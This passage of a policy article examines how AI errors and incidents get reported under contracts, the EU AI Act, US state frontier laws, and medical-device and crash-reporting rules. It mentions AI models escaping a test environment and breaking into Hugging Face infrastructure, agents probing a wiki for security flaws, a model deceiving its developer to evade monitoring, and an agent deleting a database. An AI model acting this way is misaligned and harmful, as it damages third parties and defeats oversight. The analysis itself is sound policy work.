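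Anthropic's version is the Development Partner Program. Customers that switch it on allow Anthropic to use the data they submit, including to train models. The programme has been closely connected with Claude Code, where an organisation's administrator could opt in on behalf of its programmers. Coding sessions are unusually useful for finding errors because, unlike invoice records, they often include the programmer's explanation of what is wrong with bad code.

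The companies don't appear to have published how many customers take part or how much traffic they share. A rough calculation suggests that free tokens alone account for only a small share of OpenAI's API traffic, which was about 21.6 trillion tokens a day in April 2026. About 19,600 organisations would each have to use the full 11 million free tokens every day to account for 1% of that traffic. The volume of shared traffic could be higher, because developers may share more than they get free.

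The free tokens are also most attractive to small developers. A student building a first app may find them very generous, but a company that processes a trillion tokens a year uses about 2.7 billion a day, so 11 million free tokens a day would cover 0.4% of its use. That gives the company little reason to ask its lawyers to approve the arrangement.

Members also differ from other customers in what they send. Google's unpaid terms warned users not to submit sensitive or confidential information, which rules out most hospital notes and insurance letters. They also applied the paid service's stricter data terms to users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, so traffic from those countries was missing. OpenAI let an organisation share some projects and keep others private, so a firm could share data from its experiments but not from the system that pays suppliers. Anthropic's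 programme for Claude Code excluded customers who came through Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

More data doesn't fix this kind of bias. Suppose members supply 5% of traffic and the model gets 1 in 1,000 of their requests wrong, but 3 in 1,000 of everyone else's, because other customers send more scanned letters and old forms. The overall error rate is 2.9 in 1,000, but a provider that checked every shared record perfectly would still estimate 1 in 1,000. It would do better to pay a random selection of business customers to check a few hundred outputs each and report only the results. Nobody outside each firm would need to read its documents, though some of the chosen firms would refuse.

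### Public buyers who ask for more

Governments buy enough software to set some of their own contract terms. In March 2025, the European Commission published updated model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Under the high-risk version, a supplier that has reason to believe its system doesn't conform to the clauses must correct it immediately and inform the buyer.

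That duty can cover wrong answers, because the high-risk clauses have the parties record the system's expected accuracy in an annex. If a city contracts for a letter-reading system that gets 99.5% of entries right and the supplier finds that it gets only 98% right, the shortfall is a breach that triggers notice. The standard OpenAI and Anthropic terms give the customer no such figure to enforce. But the clauses are a voluntary template, and a small town may struggle to persuade a large supplier to accept them. The annex is also useful only if its figures are accurate, and the broker's experience shows how many checks it takes to measure a low error rate.

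The US government's version, a clause the GSA issued on 28 September 2026, took effect on 19 October for new solicitations, the documents inviting companies to bid. Contracting officers, who manage government purchases, may also add it to existing contracts. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies only when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes into or comes out of the model. The clause does not cover a contractor that uses a model only in its own back office.

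MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes two duties to report, with the same 72-hour limit but different triggers.

| Contract terms | Event that triggers notice | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU model clauses, high-risk version | The supplier has reason to believe the system doesn't conform | Immediate correction, with notice to the buyer; no fixed number of hours | The public buyer | Voluntary; binding where a contract includes them |
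| GSA clause, violations | The contractor has actual knowledge of a material violation | 72 hours | The contracting officer | In force since 19 October 2026 |
| GSA clause, security | A security incident that may affect government data | As soon as possible, at most 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates | The government | In force since 19 October 2026 |

Neither GSA trigger clearly covers an ordinary wrong answer. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to design and configure the model to prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete. A model can make mistakes despite reasonable efforts, so an error alone isn't a violation. A wrong benefit payment might count as harm to the "integrity" of government data, but that duty concerns security incidents, which normally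 involve an intruder or a technical compromise. The contractor must also have "actual knowledge" of a violation, so the 72 hours don't start if it hasn't noticed one.

The GSA clause reaches further down the contract chain because contractors must pass the relevant requirements on to subcontractors that handle government data, with some exceptions. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a contractor building on someone else's model may depend on that model's provider to learn about incidents and system changes, and advises updating supplier agreements to get this information. A vendor selling to a federal hospital would therefore have a reason to demand notice of model changes from its provider, which the commercial hospital's vendor may never ask for.

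The GSA clause also gives the government ways to find errors without waiting for a report. The government may run automated tests of the model for truthfulness, bias and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. Systems that work in several steps must provide a summary of the steps they record, including through an API, so an agency could write a program to look for unusual cases. If a model enters the wrong amount for a benefit claim, the summary could help show whether it read the wrong document or misread the right one. An agency would still need people to compare a sample of entries with the original claims, and the clause lets each agency decide whether to pay them.

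## What the law requires to be reported

Laws can require reports that contracts don't, but few cover an ordinary wrong answer. Most apply only to certain products or developers and only to harm above some threshold, and the misread invoice meets neither condition.

In the table below, "high-risk" is the EU AI Act's term for a system whose purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, or that is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. "Frontier model" is the term US state laws use for a model whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold only the largest developers reach.

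| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? | In force in December 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office in some cases | No | No, on the better reading |
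| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Serious incident | Immediately | The provider first, then the authorities | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office | No | Yes, for models released since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Only in yearly summaries | Yes |
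| New York, RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Only in summaries | No; from 1 January 2027 |
| US medical-device rules | Manufacturers; hospitals | Death or serious injury; for manufacturers, also dangerous malfunctions | Usually 30 days for manufacturers, 10 working days for hospitals | Food and Drug Administration (FDA); hospitals also tell the manufacturer | Yes, without patients' names | Yes |
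| US crash-reporting order | Manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles | Crash with the system in use shortly before | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for some minor ones | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Yes, with some details removed | Yes, as amended in 2025 |

### Serious incidents with high-risk systems

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague.

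The European Commission's draft guidance counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents or malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. Whether an error must be reported depends on what it led to. If a recruitment tool misreads one date on a CV, nobody has to report it, but if the same fault causes the tool to systematically reject older applicants, it may breach discrimination law and have to be reported.

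From the text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* and the deployer's duties in Article 26, a report would work like this:

1. The deployer, such as an employer using a recruitment tool, monitors the system. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.
2. The provider reports as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The 15-day limit runs from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. An incomplete first report is acceptable.
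3. The provider investigates and corrects the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.
4. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must immediately notify the Commission of the incident.

The third step conflicts with how software teams usually work. A vendor that learns of an error tends to rewrite its prompt the same day, which could make the original fault impossible to reproduce.

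If a provider does not respond within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the deployer under the draft guidance, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a summary by the law firm Freshfields. The Act required the European Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission opened a consultation on the draft that September, announced in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*. Latvia's central bank still listed the guidance as a draft after the law changed in July 2026.

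Article 26 also requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs those systems generate, if they control them, for at least six months. This would help when errors are discovered late. If errors take 45 days on average to be discovered, with the same spread of delays as in the earlier calculation, about 98% would be discovered while a six-month log still existed, compared with 49% for a 30-day log. At an average of 90 days, the shares are 87% and 28%. However, the logs record events and may not contain the full text that the model read.

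The reports also go to the provider of the system, which is often a different company from the provider of the model inside it. If a recruitment vendor builds its tool on Claude, an employer using the tool reports to the vendor and the vendor reports to the national authority, but Article 73 doesn't require either of them to tell Anthropic. Under the 2026 amendments, a company that makes both the model and the system generally reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

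### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 may be more useful than the reporting duty, because it requires the provider to look for problems. The provider must collect and analyse data on how its high-risk system performs throughout its life, including data that deployers supply.

A vendor may be able to detect bias in a recruitment tool that individual employers can't. Suppose the tool passes 30% of male applicants and 24% of equally qualified female applicants. An employer that receives 50 applications from each group would expect 15 men and 12 women to pass. Chance alone typically moves the gap between the pass rates by about 9 percentage points either way, so the employer can't distinguish a 6-point bias from luck. If the vendor pools the results of 200 such employers, chance typically moves the gap by only about 0.6 points, which makes the bias obvious.

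Crowd scrutiny wouldn't find this bias either. Each applicant sees only her own rejection, and she may not know that software was involved.

Article 72 would give the vendor a reason to do the pooling, but a weak monitoring plan could still formally satisfy it. For example, a vendor might write a plan that counts customer complaints but never compares pass rates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the AI Omnibus, removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for these plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

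The Omnibus lets deployers, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, though the amended law doesn't oblige them to. Providers of high-risk systems could already do this.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Since the audit must calculate selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, it can reveal a bias that no applicant has complained about.

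### When the EU duties start

The Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It also postponed the deployer's duties in Article 26 to the same dates.

The start dates for Articles 72 and 73 are less clear. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) points out that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, and these two articles are in Chapter IX. In line with this, artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. But Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the delayed dates for incident reporting too.

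The Latvian central bank's reading is more convincing. Chapter III contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so until those rules apply, Article 73 has no legal category of system to cover. On this reading, a provider whose recruitment tool discriminates in December 2026 has no duty under the AI Act to report the discrimination.

Many tools will stay outside the rules even after the rules take effect. The Omnibus exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates, including copies of the same type and model sold later, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that sells its first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design to new customers without becoming subject to the reporting duty. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

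How much this exempts depends on what counts as a significant change. Vendors often replace the language model inside their products because newer models are cheaper or better. It would be reasonable to treat a new model as a significant change when it affects accuracy, but the amendments don't directly cover this case.

### The most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the US threshold. The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

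Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. GPT-4o, which powered the teddy bear, is one of these models.

The Act sets no fixed number of days, but the Code of Practice does. The Code is a voluntary document that providers can follow to show compliance, and most of the large developers have signed at least its safety chapter. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the limits for a first report:

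- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

The provider then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

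A provider can meet these deadlines only if it hears about the incident. The Code asks signatories to search for incidents in sources such as news and police reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It also asks them to make reporting easier for customers, users and others, for example by telling these groups which channels exist.

These methods are sensible, but news reports and databases contain few errors from automated pipelines. A reporting channel helps if a customer recognises the error and is willing to report it, but the Code can't oblige customers to report errors because it binds only the providers that sign it. The AI Office may learn more about how providers find out about incidents. In its first formal requests for information, on 29 August, it asked some providers about monitoring their models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s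 First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).

Three known cases give some idea of how the duty works. Each involves OpenAI's agents or a security incident, and none involves an ordinary wrong answer.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the EU AI Act but that future ones may not be.

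The second case involved a German wiki for software developers. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left links, results and hints there for other agents, and some tried to exploit security flaws in the site. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports. After they published their findings, the Commission confirmed that it had an incident report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when it had received it, so it is unclear whether OpenAI reported the incident before the researchers published.

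In the third case, known as the RubyGems incident, OpenAI filed no formal report, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported.

If developers and regulators disagree about whether a security incident involving a leading model must be reported, a provider is unlikely to report 12,000 wrong flood excesses. A lawyer could argue that the total loss is serious harm to property, but someone would first have to notice that the errors were related.

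### Catastrophic events in US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents. The law recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
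- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few specified things, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

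The flood errors are nowhere near this. In the invented example of 500 brokers, floods expose about 120 errors a year, costing clients £270,000 in total. The losses are also spread over many separate claims, and misreading a letter isn't one of the listed kinds of conduct.

Without deaths, injuries or $1 billion in damage, California law would require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in only if the models had deceived the company in the way the fourth category describes. Lawyers could dispute whether a cybersecurity evaluation counts as a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

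New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar definitions but a much shorter deadline. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or having good reason to believe so. Illinois's SB 315 is also aimed at catastrophic events.

Most of what is reported under these laws stays out of public view. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised, aggregated summaries, beginning in 2027. Secrecy makes sense for a report that describes how to steal a model, but a hospital choosing between models will learn little from the summaries. Members of the public, including a customer's employees, can also report incidents to the same California office, but an ordinary error would still fall outside the law's definition of an incident.

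Lawmakers had good reasons to set a high threshold. They wrote these laws for rare disasters in which a state needs to act within hours, and a narrow trigger makes it clear to developers when they must report. The problem is treating these laws as if they covered AI failures in general.

### Medical devices

The FDA's reporting rules cover AI inside a product if the product is a medical device. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report such deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and such injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors' own practices are not required to report either.

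AI scribes often fall outside these rules. US law excludes much administrative and patient-record software from the definition of a device, and vendors generally describe scribes as documentation tools. If Whisper adds a drug that nobody mentioned to a note and the doctor deletes it, nobody has to tell the FDA. If the patient takes the drug and is hospitalized, the duty to report still depends on whether the scribe counts as a device.

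For products that do count as medical devices, the FDA's database of reports is public, so researchers can check how well it captures AI errors. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports and judged 108 (25%) potentially related to AI. Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined reports on about 950 devices and concluded that the existing system is insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective.

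Part of the problem is that the rules assume a device either works or malfunctions. Suppose the FDA has cleared a program that finds 90% of tumours in scans. When it misses one, it may still be working within its specification, which allows for one miss in ten. A hospital might reasonably see no malfunction to report, even if the program misses 20% of tumours in one group of patients. To find that higher miss rate, someone would have to compare many scans with later diagnoses, just as the recruitment vendor would have to compare pass rates.

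The person filling in the form may also not know that AI was involved. A nurse can see that an infusion pump stopped, but a radiologist who missed a tumour may not know whether the software's failure to flag it influenced the decision.

The EU plans to rely on its medical device rules for most of these cases. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits reports under the Act to infringements of fundamental rights. If an AI scribe invented a drug and the error injured a patient, the injury would therefore be reported through the device system, provided that the scribe is a medical device.

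### Crashes of automated vehicles

Car crashes are a better example of a legal duty bringing failures to light. Since 2021, an order from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or advanced driver assistance was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies must also file monthly reports of some minor collisions involving fully automated systems.

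Under the rule, the company must report a crash even if another driver caused it, so it doesn't have to decide whether the software was at fault. Crashes are usually easy to recognise, and NHTSA can look for patterns across the reports. By contrast, Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider to find at least a reasonable likelihood of a causal link between its system and the incident, which could take weeks in a long pipeline.

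In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, after 22 reports of crashes and unexpected driving, some of which it had received under the order. Several cars had hit gates, chains or parked vehicles. Waymo later recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles because of collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Such reports can reveal a pattern that a passer-by who saw one taxi bump into a chain at low speed would have had little reason to suspect.

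The system still depends on honest reports. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The omission came to light because there was a video and other agencies were investigating. A regulator would rarely have such evidence to check a report about a wrong database entry.

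Crash counts can also mislead, because companies with better data connections to their cars learn of more crashes. NHTSA warns against using the raw numbers to compare manufacturers. A similar reporting rule for AI models would make a provider that monitors its customers' systems look worse than one that doesn't.

### Five failures under these laws

The table applies the rules as of December 2026 to five failures. The third column covers the laws in California, New York and Illinois, including those not yet in force.

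| Failure | EU AI Act | US state frontier laws | Other rules | Must anyone tell an authority now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model misreads an invoice | No duty, because the system isn't high-risk | No | None aimed at the error | No |
| A tool screens job applicants with a bias | The vendor must report from December 2027 if the tool infringes rights, unless an older design is exempt | No | New York City requires a published bias audit | No, though an audit may reveal it |
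| A scribe invents a line in a medical note | Little or no duty; device rules take priority if the scribe is a device | No | Device rules in the US and EU apply if it is a device and the harm is serious enough | Rarely |
| An agent deletes a company's database | The model's provider must report if the harm to property is serious and the model has systemic risk | Only if the damage is catastrophic | EU data-protection law applies if personal data is lost | Sometimes |
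| An agent breaks into a third party's system | The model's provider must report a serious incident, within 5 days under the Code if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | Only with injury, catastrophic harm or certain kinds of deception | Data-protection and cybersecurity laws may apply to the victim or to software makers | Often in the EU; rarely under the US frontier laws |

The deleted database is the least obvious case. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, treats the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. If the database held customers' records, the company must tell its data regulator within 72 hours unless the loss is unlikely to put people at risk. A company that restores everything from a backup within an hour may not have to report the loss.

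The GDPR report also describes the lost data rather than the agent's behaviour. The company has to explain what happened and what it is doing about it, and it might mention the model, but the regulator has no duty to tell the provider. If 30 companies lost databases because the same agent misunderstood the same command, the reports could go to 30 different officials, each of whom attributes the loss to a customer's carelessness.

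A break-in can trigger several reporting duties at once. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). The law covers products such as phone apps, desktop programs and connected toys, according to Mondaq's *Connected Devices And Software* (2026).

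If an agent used a flaw in such a product to break in, the product's maker might therefore have to report it four days before the agent's developer would have to. The rule might not apply, because the law refers to exploitation by a malicious actor, and an agent that strayed outside a test may not count as one.

In most of these cases, the laws apply to harms that somebody would probably have noticed anyway. A company knows when its database is gone, and a victim with decent security may detect a break-in. The main exception is the biased screening, where the monitoring duty in Article 72 could make the biggest difference.

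### Would broader duties flood regulators?

The usual objection to broader reporting duties is that regulators would receive so many trivial reports that they would miss the important ones. A rough calculation gives this some support. Suppose an API produces 2.5 billion answers a day, as OpenAI's might, and 1 in 10,000 is wrong (an invented rate), which makes 250,000 wrong answers. If people read 2% of the answers and recognise 20% of the errors they read, a duty to report every recognised error would generate 1,000 reports a day, or 365,000 a year, from one company's API.

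A regulator can handle that volume, at least in principle, since the FDA receives more than two million device reports a year. But a collection that large can be hard to use. In a sample of the FDA's reports, a third didn't contain enough information to tell whether AI was involved, and adding more reports like those won't help much.

The GDPR also supports the objection. In November 2025, after seven years of breach notifications, the Commission proposed requiring them only for breaches likely to put people at high risk and extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. After the AI Omnibus came into force, White & Case reported that the GDPR changes were still under negotiation.

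However, the objection applies mainly to sending every error to a regulator. Ordinary errors are more useful to the model's provider, which can fix them. Suppose each of the 500 brokers checks 50 letters a month. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, they would find about 25 wrong excesses a month among the 25,000 letters if clerks recognised them all. A single broker would find one every 20 months and think little of it. A provider that received all 25 would probably notice within weeks that its model confuses old and new figures.

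Brokers would also mistakenly report errors caused by their own software. Even if nine reports in ten were wrong, the provider would receive about 250 a month on this subject. One employee could read them, particularly if a model sorted them first. The provider could then send the regulator quarterly counts of confirmed faults and affected customers.

Existing rules separate urgent reports from routine ones. NHTSA requires reports of serious crashes within five days and of some minor ones monthly, and the FDA accepts quarterly summaries for many device malfunctions. A similar rule for AI might require serious harm to be reported to a regulator immediately and repeated errors to be reported to the provider promptly, with no report needed for a one-off mistake that a clerk has corrected.

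Business customers could reasonably object that a client's lawyer might later use each report against them as an admission of a mistake. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. US pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. In return, the aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations. A neutral body could collect reports of AI errors in the same way and pass the anonymised examples to providers.

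Aviation's near-miss reporting would be harder to copy for an AI pipeline, because a pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway usually knows straight away, while an insurance broker with the wrong excess in its database won't find out until someone checks the letter. A legal duty to report could also discourage checking, just as a contractual one could, so the law would need to require firms to check a minimum sample of automated decisions about people's money, jobs or health.
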